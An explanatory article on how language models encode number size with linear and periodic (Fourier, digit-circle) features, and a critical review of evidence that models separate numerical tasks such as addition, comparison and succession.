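# How Neural Networks Separate Numerical Tasks While Sharing an Encoding of Magnitude

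## What does it mean to separate a task from a number's size?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and the same number can have very different roles in that text. The number 3 is the size of a set in "I have a total of 3 apples", a position in a sequence in "The number after two is three", and both a factor and the result in "The product of 1 and 3 is 3". *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) uses these and similar sentences to compare how four language models represent the numbers 1 to 9 internally.

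Given 3 and 4, a model should produce 7 for a sum, 12 for a product and 4 for the larger of the two. The network's *task-specific logic* is whatever makes it treat the same 3 differently in each task. Yet all three answers depend on the same facts about 3, such as that it is one more than 2 and one less than 4. A network could represent those facts in a *magnitude encoding*, the part of a number's internal representation that changes steadily with the number's size. The puzzle is how one network keeps the tasks apart while preserving the order and spacing of numbers that all the tasks depend on.

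Sharing an encoding across tasks reduces how much a network has to learn, while separating the tasks protects against interference. If addition, comparison and counting all draw on one ordered encoding, whatever the network learns about the place of 3 from one task is available to the others, and it can generalise to cases that were rare in its training. But when two tasks use the same part of the network's state, signals that serve one can corrupt the other. Hu and colleagues start from this tension. They cite an argument by Huh and colleagues (2024) that networks converge on a shared representation as they grow. On the other side, they cite experiments by Yang and colleagues (2019), in which networks that learned many cognitive tasks developed specialised groups of units. Hu and colleagues propose that the relations between numbers stay the same while their location changes with the task.

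### Inside a transformer

All four models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, so "3" and "three" are different tokens. It turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of values) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and uses a vector of 4,096 values at each token position.

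The layers do not overwrite the vector; they add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream* and treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of such models, write it as a sum. In slightly simpler notation, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

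$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the contributions of the two halves of layer $k$, attention and the MLP. The vector of values that the network computes at one layer for one token is an *activation*. When researchers speak of a model's representation of 3 in some sentence, they usually mean the activation at the token "3".

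Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several *attention heads* that work in parallel. A head scores how relevant each available position is to the current one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current position's stream. The activation at the first 3 in "The product of 1 and 3 is 3" can therefore carry information about the word "product". In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, two of the four models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so in "3 times 4 is" the activation at the 3 cannot reflect the multiplication, because "times" comes later. BERT, an older model that learned by filling in blanks, draws on positions on both sides. In the left-to-right models, only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and the prediction of the next token comes from there.

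The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It consists of *neurons*, typically four times as many as the stream has values. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the stream, passes the sum through a nonlinear function (a common one turns negative values into zero), and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. The weights in those sums and those inside the attention heads are the model's *parameters*. Training sets the parameters, which then stay fixed while the activations change with each prompt.

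### Directions that do and do not interfere

A model has thousands of values at each position, so it can encode a number's size along a *direction*, a fixed pattern across many values, instead of reserving a single value for it. A few such directions and all their combinations make up a *subspace*. Elhage and colleagues point out that a layer can send different information to different later layers by storing it in different subspaces.

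A stream with only two values could encode size along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) and the task along v = (0.8, −0.6), with +1 for addition and −1 for multiplication. The number 3 would then be 3u + v = (2.6, 1.8) under addition and 3u − v = (1.0, 3.0) under multiplication. Both values change with the task, but a later layer can still recover the size by multiplying each value by the matching entry of u and adding the results. This gives 2.6 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 3 under addition and 1.0 × 0.6 + 3.0 × 0.8 = 3 under multiplication. The same calculation with v gives +1 for addition and −1 for multiplication. The two readings don't interfere because u and v are *orthogonal*, or at right angles, which means that multiplying their matching entries and adding the results gives zero (0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0).

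Suppose the task ran along (1, 0) instead, which is not at right angles to u. The same reading of size would give 3.6 for the number 3 under addition and 3.4 for the number 4 under multiplication. The task would interfere with the reading of size, making the smaller number look larger.

Tasks could also separate more thoroughly, with size itself running along u under addition and along v under multiplication. The number 3 would then be (1.8, 2.4) when the model adds and (2.4, −1.8) when it multiplies, and a layer that reads along u would get 3 in the first case and 0 in the second. Within each task, however, the numbers would keep their order and spacing, so 3 would still lie halfway between 2 and 4, at a distance of 1 from both. *Task segregation* covers both arrangements. It means that representations of the same numbers fall into distinct groups, or along distinct directions, depending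 on the task.

Nobody can inspect 4,096 dimensions by eye, so researchers use summary measures. *Cosine similarity* is the product of two vectors, computed as above, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. The two versions of 3 in the first example, (2.6, 1.8) and (1.0, 3.0), have a cosine similarity of 0.8. *Principal components* are the orthogonal directions along which a set of vectors varies most, ordered from most variation to least. The top few components of a model's activations for 1 to 9 in multiplication sentences define a "multiplication subspace", which researchers can compare with the subspace for addition.

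Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, which is an imperfect guide to importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify inputs by two features, one simple and one complex, and classified new inputs correctly by both. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over half of the variance and the complex one for about 5%. The top components showed clear clusters for the simple feature and hardly any trace of the complex one. Size is a fairly simple property of a number, unlike primality, so a plot of number representations may well overstate how much of a model's computation depends on size.

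### Ablation and patching

Measures like these describe activations, but researchers have to intervene to find out what an activation does. In *ablation*, they remove or neutralise a component or a direction, for instance by setting a head's output to zero or to its average, and then test what the network can no longer do.

*Activation patching* replaces a component's output with its output from another run, instead of removing it. For example, a researcher runs the model on "3 + 4 =" and "3 × 4 =" and stores the activations, then runs the addition prompt again with one head's output copied from the multiplication run. If the answer shifts from 7 towards 12, that head carries something about the operation. Patching from "5 + 4 =" would instead look for a component that carries the first operand, and the researcher would check for a shift towards 9. The choice of the second prompt therefore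 determines what the experiment can detect.

With enough of these tests, researchers can map a *circuit*, the subset of a network's components that carries out a given task. A circuit is necessary if performance falls without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers replace all activations outside the circuit with those from a different prompt. Few small circuits are both necessary and sufficient. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, and they note that many behaviours have several redundant pathways. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing, since another component may compensate for its loss.

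### Three places to look for separation

A model could separate addition from multiplication in three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. The tasks could be separate in its *representations*, with numbers lying along different directions in each task; in its *computation*, with different neurons or heads performing each task; or in its *weights*, with different parameters responsible for each.

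A network can separate two tasks even when its individual neurons respond to both, so an analysis that only sorts neurons into groups can miss the separation. In the two-value example, each value changes with both size and task, but the directions for size and task are perfectly separate. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found the same arrangement in networks that had learned 11 cognitive tasks. They chose two tasks with no shared requirements: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Then they looked for a *double dissociation*, in which damage to one part impairs only one task and damage to another part impairs only the other. In one type of network, dividing the neurons by how strongly each responded to each task gave a dissociation score of 0.00, and a search for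 a better division reached only 0.08. When they rotated the coordinates and ablated directions instead of neurons, the score rose to 0.37, and a more flexible linear map raised it to 0.47.

Saha and colleagues also report separate subspaces for syntax and meaning in language models. In these models, they tested whether related sentences lie close together in the right subspace, but not whether ablation harms one ability and spares the other, so their causal evidence comes from the much smaller networks.

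Networks can also have similar representations without computing similar functions, and the reverse. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed this in *Not all solutions are created equal* by analysing two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough for exact mathematics. The task constrained the representation only in networks that were robust to noise in their parameters. The result shows that such mismatches are possible, but it is little evidence of how often they occur in large models. Lampinen and colleagues give a more extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which calculates with data that stays encrypted throughout. Every step is correct, but no simple reading of the intermediate values reveals what they stand for. The technique is also very slow, and they suggest this may hint at why learned systems tend towards more readable formats.

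A parameter can also have no effect on a given task. For example, a neuron that reads along v receives nothing from a task whose activations lie along u. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* to motivate a method for splitting a network's parameters into parts. They divided the weight matrices of a small language model (four layers, 67 million parameters) into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction, and optimised the pieces so that only a few matter on any one input. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads. Two tasks could therefore share every head in a layer and still depend on different parameters inside those heads.

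A head can also matter a great deal during a run without storing the relevant ability in its weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared base models with versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions. They copied either the activations or the weights of single components from the trained version into the base model. For an instruction to answer in capital letters, copying activations identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified mostly neurons in early layers, with little overlap between the two sets. Ablating a few of the heads sharply degraded performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it, and restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads gather and route a signal that the neurons supply. Their tasks concerned formatting, not arithmetic.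 If arithmetic works in a similar way, a head whose ablation destroys multiplication but spares addition may only relay the multiplication signal, and the parameters that produce it may lie several layers earlier.

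## How do language models encode a number's size?

The activation at a number token contains a magnitude encoding, which rises steadily with the number, and *Fourier features*, which repeat. Fourier features are directions in which a number's position moves around a circle of fixed period. On a circle of period 10, each step of one is a tenth of a turn, so 7, 17 and 27 all land on the same point, but they have different magnitude encodings.

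### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both parts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and similar structure in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran GPT-J on whole numbers and examined the residual stream after the first layer. For 0 to 99, the first principal component was close to a straight line in the number. (It jumped sharply at 100, so the model seems to encode three-digit numbers differently.) A Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a set of values repeats at each period, showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They combined the two findings in one formula for the activation at a number $a$:

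$$h(a) = C\,B(a)^T, \quad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

The list $B(a)$ holds the number itself and, for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the two coordinates of a point on a circle. Each column of the matrix $C$ is the direction in the residual stream that carries one entry of the list. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit $C$ to the model's activations. With a single circle, the points would trace an ordinary helix as the number grows, so they call the shape with four circles a generalised helix. They included period 100 partly because its signal was large and partly because our number system is base 10.

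The angles for four numbers show what each part contributes:

| Number | Steady part | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0° | 72° | 216° | 57.6° |
| 17 | 17 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 61.2° |
| 18 | 18 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 64.8° |
| 27 | 27 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 97.2° |

The numbers 17 and 27 have the same positions on the three short circles, which have periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the steady part and the long circle separate them. The numbers 17 and 18 are close together on the steady part and the long circle because they are almost the same size, but they are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle and well apart on the other two short circles. The period-2 circle encodes only whether a number is odd or even, so 16 and 18 are at the same point on it.

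Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether the models use this structure. They gave GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix formula's approximation of the activation for the right number, and measured how much the model's score for the right answer rose. The real activation raised the score by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, the top nine principal components (which have as many terms as the helix) by 6.13, and a polynomial in the number by only 3.09. The four circles without the line raised it by 6.83, so addition seems to depend mostly on the circles. The helix did less well on some other tasks. When GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16 and the principal components by 6.65, which suggests that multiplication uses structure that the formula leaves out.

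### Why comparison needs the line and the last digit needs the circles

The short circles cannot put numbers in order, because a circle has no larger or smaller end. On the circle of period 10, for example, 19 is next to both 20 and 10. The steady part makes comparison easy, since a layer can read both numbers along the same direction, subtract, and check the sign. Part of a long circle can also be used this way over a limited range. The cosine for period 100, for instance, falls steadily as the number goes from 0 to 50, then rises again.

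There is some causal evidence that models compare numbers in this way. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues located low-dimensional subspaces that encode numerical facts about people, such as birth years. Changing activations within those subspaces changed the models' answers about who was born first. However, the models were recalling these facts, and they may treat numerals in a prompt differently.

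A weighted sum that rises steadily with a number cannot track its last digit, which climbs to 9 and drops back to 0 every ten steps. A more complicated calculation could in principle recover the digit from the steadily rising part of the encoding, but it would need great precision. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) recovered number size from a single direction in Mistral-7B with a median error of 2.3% on simple synthetic prompts and 19% on scientific papers. At 570, a 2.3% error is about 13, which is too large to identify the last digit.

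The circles make it easy to recover. For a number $a$, a layer can give each possible last digit $d$ the score

$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi (a-d)}{10} = \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10}\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{10} + \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10}\sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{10}$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the number's two coordinates on the circle, with fixed weights for each $d$, and the correct digit always scores highest. For 17, the digit 7 scores 1, but 6 and 8 score 0.81, which leaves little room for noise. If the layer adds the matching scores for periods 2 and 5, the total for 7 is 3, while 6 and 8 fall to 0.12 and no wrong digit exceeds 0.5. This may be why models also have circles of period 2 and 5, even though the circle of period 10 already has a separate point for every last digit.

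A single attention head can encode both a number's rough size and its exact last digit. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied prompts in which the model has to infer a constant from examples and add it to a new number. Given 5 → 8 and 12 → 15, for example, it should turn 31 into 34. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they reduced the mechanism to three attention heads, each with a six-dimensional subspace. Four of the dimensions encode the unit digit with periods 2, 5 and 10, and two encode magnitude with long-period waves. Magnitude therefore lies along part of a wave, whereas in GPT-J it lies along a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace the addition itself down to single neurons in GPT-J.

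### Whole numbers or separate digits?

A model could also encode 375 as three separate digits, without using its overall size. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, suspected this because of the mistakes models make. When a model gets 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833 wrong, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model added sizes with a little noise, its wrong answers should cluster around the right one.

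They then trained *probes*, simple models that predict a property from activations. Each probe mapped an activation to a point on a circle, and the angle of that point gave one digit. On numbers held out from training, the probes recovered every base-10 digit 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, the accuracy was below 20%. A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle was right less than 1% of the time. Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, while Mistral has one token per digit, so how a model splits up numbers does not explain the result.

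To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, and asked the model to add zero. The model gave the exact number intended 10–15% of the time and came close about half the time. A comparable edit along a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit circles clearly matter, but the model probably has other sources of information about the number, since so few edits produced the exact result.

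Digit circles and the helix are also similar. The circle for the units digit is the Fourier feature of period 10. The circle for the tens digit resembles the Fourier feature of period 100, except that its angle changes only when the tens digit does. From 19 to 20 it turns by 36°, while the period-100 feature turns by 3.6°. The two angles never differ by more than 32.4°, so a probe for one will pick up much of the other.

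The results on comparison are harder to reconcile with a steady encoding of size. Levy and Geva asked Llama which of two numbers was larger when they differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when that digit was the units, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. A model that compared noisy estimates of size should have done by far the best on the hundreds, where the numbers are furthest apart.

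### How far do models agree?

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at the same periods, 2, 5 and 10, in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in language models of other designs, and in older word vectors such as GloVe. They also found them in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, so such peaks may reflect little more than people's fondness for round numbers.

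A stricter test is whether a linear classifier can read the last digit from a number's vector. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and scored the classifiers from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). The transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, stayed at chance even though its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

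They use a simple construction to prove that this can happen. Suppose a network encodes a two-digit number as a single value, its last digit plus $B$ times its tens digit. If $B$ is 0.01, 17 becomes 7.01 and 27 becomes 7.02, and numbers with the same last digit form tight groups. If $B$ is 1, 17 and 26 both become 8, and the groups overlap. The peak at period 10 is equally high in both cases because it depends only on the average of each group.

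Whether the groups separate depends on what the network can learn from context. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each text with those from another text, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to overall frequency, the score fell to chance but the peaks remained. Existing models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters pass the test almost perfectly for periods 2, 5 and 10, so their agreement is real.

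The remainders that classifiers can recover from a model seem to depend on the base used to write the numbers in its training data. In the transformer trained on ordinary text, classifiers performed near chance on remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9. When Fu and colleagues trained models on addition in base 15, classifiers could recover remainders for 3, 5 and 15.

### Three effects from human experiments

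Psychologists faced a similar problem with people. They could not inspect people's internal representations, so they used reaction times. Moyer and Landauer (1967) asked students at Stanford University to pick the larger of two digits. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) recounts that the students were slower and made slightly more errors when the digits were close together. This is called the *distance effect*. For example, people compare 1 and 9 faster than 1 and 2. Later experiments added the *size effect*, in which people compare small numbers faster than large ones the same distance apart (1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9). The *ratio effect* combines the two, with comparison getting faster as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller one rises.

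The usual explanation is a mental number line on which nearby points are hard to tell apart. Placing each number at its logarithm produces all three effects, because the gap between two numbers then depends only on their ratio. For example, the gap between 1 and 2 is 0.69, while the gap between 8 and 9 is only 0.12. Evenly spaced points would produce the distance effect but not the size effect.

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every pair of numbers, so it has no useful reaction time. Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, used cosine similarity instead, assuming that more similar activations would take longer to tell apart. They tested the numbers 1 to 9 in six models, including BERT and GPT-2. For the distance effect, they averaged the similarities of all pairs at each distance, and a straight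 line explained 95% of the variation in those averages. For the size effect, they averaged over pairs with the same smaller number, and a straight line explained 65% overall and 84% when they used digits rather than words. For the ratio effect, a falling exponential curve explained 79%. Hu and colleagues, in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, later applied the same three measures within each task and found that the size effect varies most between tasks.

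Averaging makes these fits look tidier than the data. The line for the distance effect is fitted to eight points, which average results from 36 pairs, and the point for distance 8 comes from a single pair.

Cosine similarity can also produce a size effect where there is no compression. Suppose a model's activations had two values, the number itself and a constant 5, so that 1 was (1, 5) and 9 was (9, 5). The numbers would be evenly spaced, but the cosine similarity would be 0.983 between 1 and 2 and 0.999 between 8 and 9, because the angle between neighbours shrinks as the numbers grow. A size effect in cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence for a logarithmic number line.

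A model's answers are more direct evidence than similarities. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a transformer only on artificial sequences from randomly generated programs, then tested whether it could pick the larger of two three-digit numbers. With 8,192 worked examples in its prompt, it was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, and 68% when their ratio was 14 to 15. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich call this the distance effect, although they grouped the pairs by ratio.

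A simpler explanation than a sense of size is that the model compares only the first digits and guesses when they match. It would always be right on three-digit numbers in the ratio 1 to 2, because they never share a first digit. At 14 to 15, with numbers spread evenly over the three-digit range, it would be right about 68% of the time, which is what Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich observed.

### Is the line linear or logarithmic?

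How language models appear to space numbers depends heavily on how researchers measure the spacing. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) projected the models' activations for numbers near successive powers of ten onto one direction, then calculated the factor by which the gaps grow from one power to the next. Even spacing gives a factor of 10 and logarithmic spacing a factor of 1. Along the first principal component, six models had factors between 0.54 and 1.33, which is roughly logarithmic or more compressed. When they instead used the direction that best predicted the numbers themselves, the factors ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. Mistral-7B's factor was 1.05 with the first method and 14.87 with the second, although the two figures come from different layers.

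AlQuabeh and colleagues argue that the second method distorts the spacing because it fits a direction to the true values. This is plausible, but their control raises a doubt about the first method too. They repeated the analysis with random strings of letters, ordered by length. In Pythia-2.8B, the factor was 0.53 for the letter strings and 0.54 for the numbers, and the strings were almost as well ordered as the numbers. Some of the apparent compression may therefore come from the length of the numerals.

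*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the encoding is logarithmic by comparing distances between whole activations. The study placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in short sentences and tested whether the distance between two activations followed the difference between the numbers or the difference between their logarithms. At the best layers of Llama-3-8B, logarithms explained 83–88% of the variation and plain differences 14–32%. Logarithms also fit better at every layer in the second half of Llama and Mistral, and in a later test on Qwen2.5. Straight-line distance and cosine gave the same result, so the angle problem above cannot explain it. Numeral length cannot explain it either, because it accounted for only 8–15% of the variation, compared with 55–63% for the logarithm of the number.

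Cacioli claims only that the distances are compressed, since other smooth compressive curves would fit about as well. The choice of numbers also hides the circles. Of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards, every one except 15 itself ends in zero, so those 16 share the same point on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. The set is therefore well suited to measuring the steady part, but it cannot show how much the circles add to the distance between numbers such as 17 and 18.

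There is also evidence for a linear encoding. The first component in GPT-J is straight, and Cacioli discusses work by Zhu and colleagues (2025) in which linear probes were better at predicting numbers than at predicting their logarithms. Cacioli argues that a linear probe can succeed on a smooth logarithmic curve because the curve is nearly straight over short stretches. This does not explain the GPT-J result, which covers 0 to 99, a range so wide that 10 lies about halfway between 1 and 99 on a logarithmic scale. More likely, the GPT-J result and Cacioli's describe different things. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at one direction after the first layer of one model, while Cacioli measured distances across all directions in the later layers of other models. Numbers can be evenly spaced along one direction even when the overall distances between them are compressed.

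These distances also depend on how the numbers are written. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), several models rated the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Their ratings reflected both the difference between the numbers' logarithms and the number of character changes needed to turn one numeral into the other. By the second measure, 100 is closer to 900 than to 99.

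The evidence for a logarithmic line is weaker for single digits than for numbers from 1 to 1,000. When Shah and colleagues arranged 1 to 9 on a line according to their similarities, the positions had an average correlation of only 0.56 with the logarithms, and 2 and 9 were the furthest out of place. Tasks could share either a linear or a logarithmic line. Both keep the numbers in order but space them differently, with 3 halfway between 2 and 4 on a linear line and closer to 4 on a logarithmic one.

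## Does the same number look different in different tasks?

In Qwen2.5-Math, the activations for the numbers 1 to 9 fall into groups according to the kind of sentence that contains them. It is harder to tell whether those groups reflect the tasks themselves or just the words and other numbers in the sentences.

### Nine numbers in eleven tasks

Hu and colleagues took their tasks from research on how people think about numbers and wrote five sentences for each. Addition and multiplication count as two tasks each. In the *pre-equal* version, the target (the number whose activation they record) is an operand, and in the *post-equal* version it is the result. The published examples cover nine of the eleven tasks:

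| Task | Example | Target | Numbers before the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | I have a total of 3 apples | 3 | none |
| Greater-than | A number bigger than two is three | three | two |
| Smaller-than | A number lower than two is one | one | two |
| Successor | The number after two is three | three | two |
| Predecessor | The number before four is three | three | four |
| Multiplication, pre-equal | The product of 1 and 3 is 3 | first 3 | 1 |
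| Addition, post-equal | Zero added to three gives three | second three | zero, three |
| Parity | The set of odd numbers includes three | three | none |
| Primality | Example of prime value is 5 | 5 | none |

They wrote the numbers as digits and as English words, and ran the sentences through BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math. They recorded the activation at the target token in the layer 75% of the way through each model. They report that other middle and late layers preserve the same organisation. For most analyses, they used only the digits and averaged over sentences.

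The choice of token limits what the experiment can reveal about computation. In "The number after two is three", a left-to-right model has to work out the answer at "is", where it predicts the next token. When it processes "three", the answer is already in the text. The activation at "three" shows how the context has changed the model's representation of 3, which may have little to do with how the model finds a successor.

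### What the plots show

Hu and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions to see how the tasks were arranged. In BERT, the comparison, arithmetic and ordinal tasks (successor and predecessor) overlap considerably. The tasks form more distinct groups in Qwen2.5-Math. Addition and multiplication separate into two groups that look roughly symmetrical in the post-equal condition, and parity and primality are easier to tell apart. In both models, digits and words occupy different regions, and the numbers stay in order within each group.

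These plots come from t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours together when it flattens high-dimensional data. For each point $i$, it gives every other point $j$ a score that depends on the distance $d_{ij}$ between them:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

It then arranges the points on the page so that similar scores, calculated from the distances between them there, match these as closely as possible. The method sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting known as the *perplexity*. As a result, t-SNE spreads out dense groups and shrinks sparse ones.

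A t-SNE plot can also hide differences in the distances between groups. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, plotted three groups of 50 points, with one pair of groups five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50 the plot showed the difference, but at lower values the groups looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each group, none of the perplexities they tried showed the distances well. Hu and colleagues do not report the perplexity they used.

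t-SNE can also hide how weak a separation is, which is a more serious problem for comparing BERT with Qwen2.5-Math. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the same perfectly clustered plot can come from data with strong clusters or with almost none. This is because adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction in the formula by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, so the scores stay the same.

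Suppose points in the same task are at a distance of 1 and points in different tasks at a distance of 2. Adding 99 to every squared distance changes 1 and 4 to 100 and 103, so the distances become 10 and about 10.15. Points in different tasks are now almost as close together as points in the same task, but the t-SNE plot would be the same as before. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random variation specific to each point has roughly this effect, because it pushes all the points apart by a similar amount.

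The plot does depend on which points are closest to each other, so the groups in Qwen2.5-Math are probably real in that limited sense. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier evaluations of such methods and concluded that t-SNE is suitable for identifying clusters, but not for judging how far apart they are or how cleanly labelled classes separate. The plot is therefore not good evidence that Qwen2.5-Math separates tasks more finely than BERT, or that the apparent symmetry between addition and multiplication is real.

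One better measure is the *silhouette score*, $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is a point's average distance to its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. Researchers can calculate it from the full activations. In the example above, it would fall from 0.5 to about 0.015 while the plot stayed the same.

Hu and colleagues also have some evidence that doesn't depend on t-SNE. They projected Qwen2.5-Math's activations onto their first two principal components, together with activations from 450 real Wikipedia sentences and 900 Wikipedia fragments with numbers inserted at random. Quantity and multiplication occupied different regions in this projection too, although the two components captured only a limited share of the variance. Their measurements of subspace overlap, which use many more components, also point to separation.

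### The missing size effects

The distance and ratio effects hold in both models for every task that Hu and colleagues fitted. They left out parity and primality, which have a different structure. The size effect, in which larger numbers are more similar to each other, also holds across tasks in BERT. In Qwen2.5-Math, it holds for greater-than and successor but not for smaller-than and predecessor. The pre-equal and post-equal versions of arithmetic show a similar split.

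Hu and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5-Math "prioritizes logical structure over general magnitude encoding". They add that the similarity between greater-than and successor suggests the model embeds the logic of the two tasks similarly. This is a natural reading, since a number's successor is always greater and its predecessor is always smaller. A model that encoded the direction of a relation would group the tasks this way.

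But smaller-than and predecessor still show strong distance and ratio effects, so the magnitude encoding remains in those tasks. Its spacing has changed in some way, though the measure of the size effect makes it hard to tell how.

Experiments with people keep the distance between the two numbers constant, but the measure from Shah and colleagues relates the similarity of each pair to its smaller number without controlling for distance. Among the numbers 1 to 9, pairs whose smaller number is 1 are 4.5 apart on average, while the only pair whose smaller number is 8 is 1 apart. Pairs of larger numbers are closer together on average, so the measure shows a size effect even when the number line is evenly spaced.

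It also means that one number out of place can make the effect appear or disappear. The table below gives the strength of each effect for three imaginary number lines, as a correlation across all 36 pairs, assuming that similarity falls in proportion to distance on the line:

| Position of the numbers | Distance effect | Size effect | Ratio effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
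| Evenly spaced, but 1 is two steps too low | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Evenly spaced, but 9 is two steps too high | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.72 |

With 36 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Moving 9 drops the size effect below this threshold but keeps the other two above it, as in the smaller-than and predecessor tasks. Moving 1 keeps all three above it, as in greater-than and successor.

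These numbers are to be expected to be out of place in these tasks, because they have to be paired with numbers outside the range 1 to 9. In the smaller-than and predecessor tasks, 9 has to follow a larger number, most likely 10, as in "A number lower than ten is nine". In the greater-than and successor tasks, 1 most likely appears with 0. Shah and colleagues left 0 and 10 out of their study because 0 has a different frequency distribution in text and numbers above 9 require place value. They thought bargain prices might explain why 9 was out of place even without any context.

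This explanation is speculative, and it does not easily account for BERT, which processed the same sentences and kept its size effect. Qwen2.5-Math would have to be more sensitive than BERT to the neighbouring number. Hu and colleagues could easily test the explanation by refitting the effects on 2 to 8 alone, or by comparing only pairs at the same distance. They could also test whether the size effects differ significantly between tasks, because a correlation of 0.34 in one task would count as a size effect and a correlation of 0.32 in another would not, though the two are almost identical.

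### The words and numbers around the target

The neighbouring number could also explain why greater-than resembles successor, even without a misplaced 1 or 9. In the published examples, both sentences mention two and then three, and they differ only in that one begins "A number bigger than" and the other "The number after". The smaller-than and predecessor examples both mention a larger number before the target. If the activation at the target retains some information about the earlier number, the four tasks will form the same two pairs even if the model represents nothing about their logic.

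Models can encode the relation between two numbers in a prompt. Yuchi and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations which of two numbers was larger. These classifiers were usually more accurate than recovering each number's size separately and comparing the two, and much more accurate in four of the seven open models. However, the prompts asked the model to compare the numbers. Nobody has shown that models encode the relation as strongly when a sentence merely mentions two numbers.

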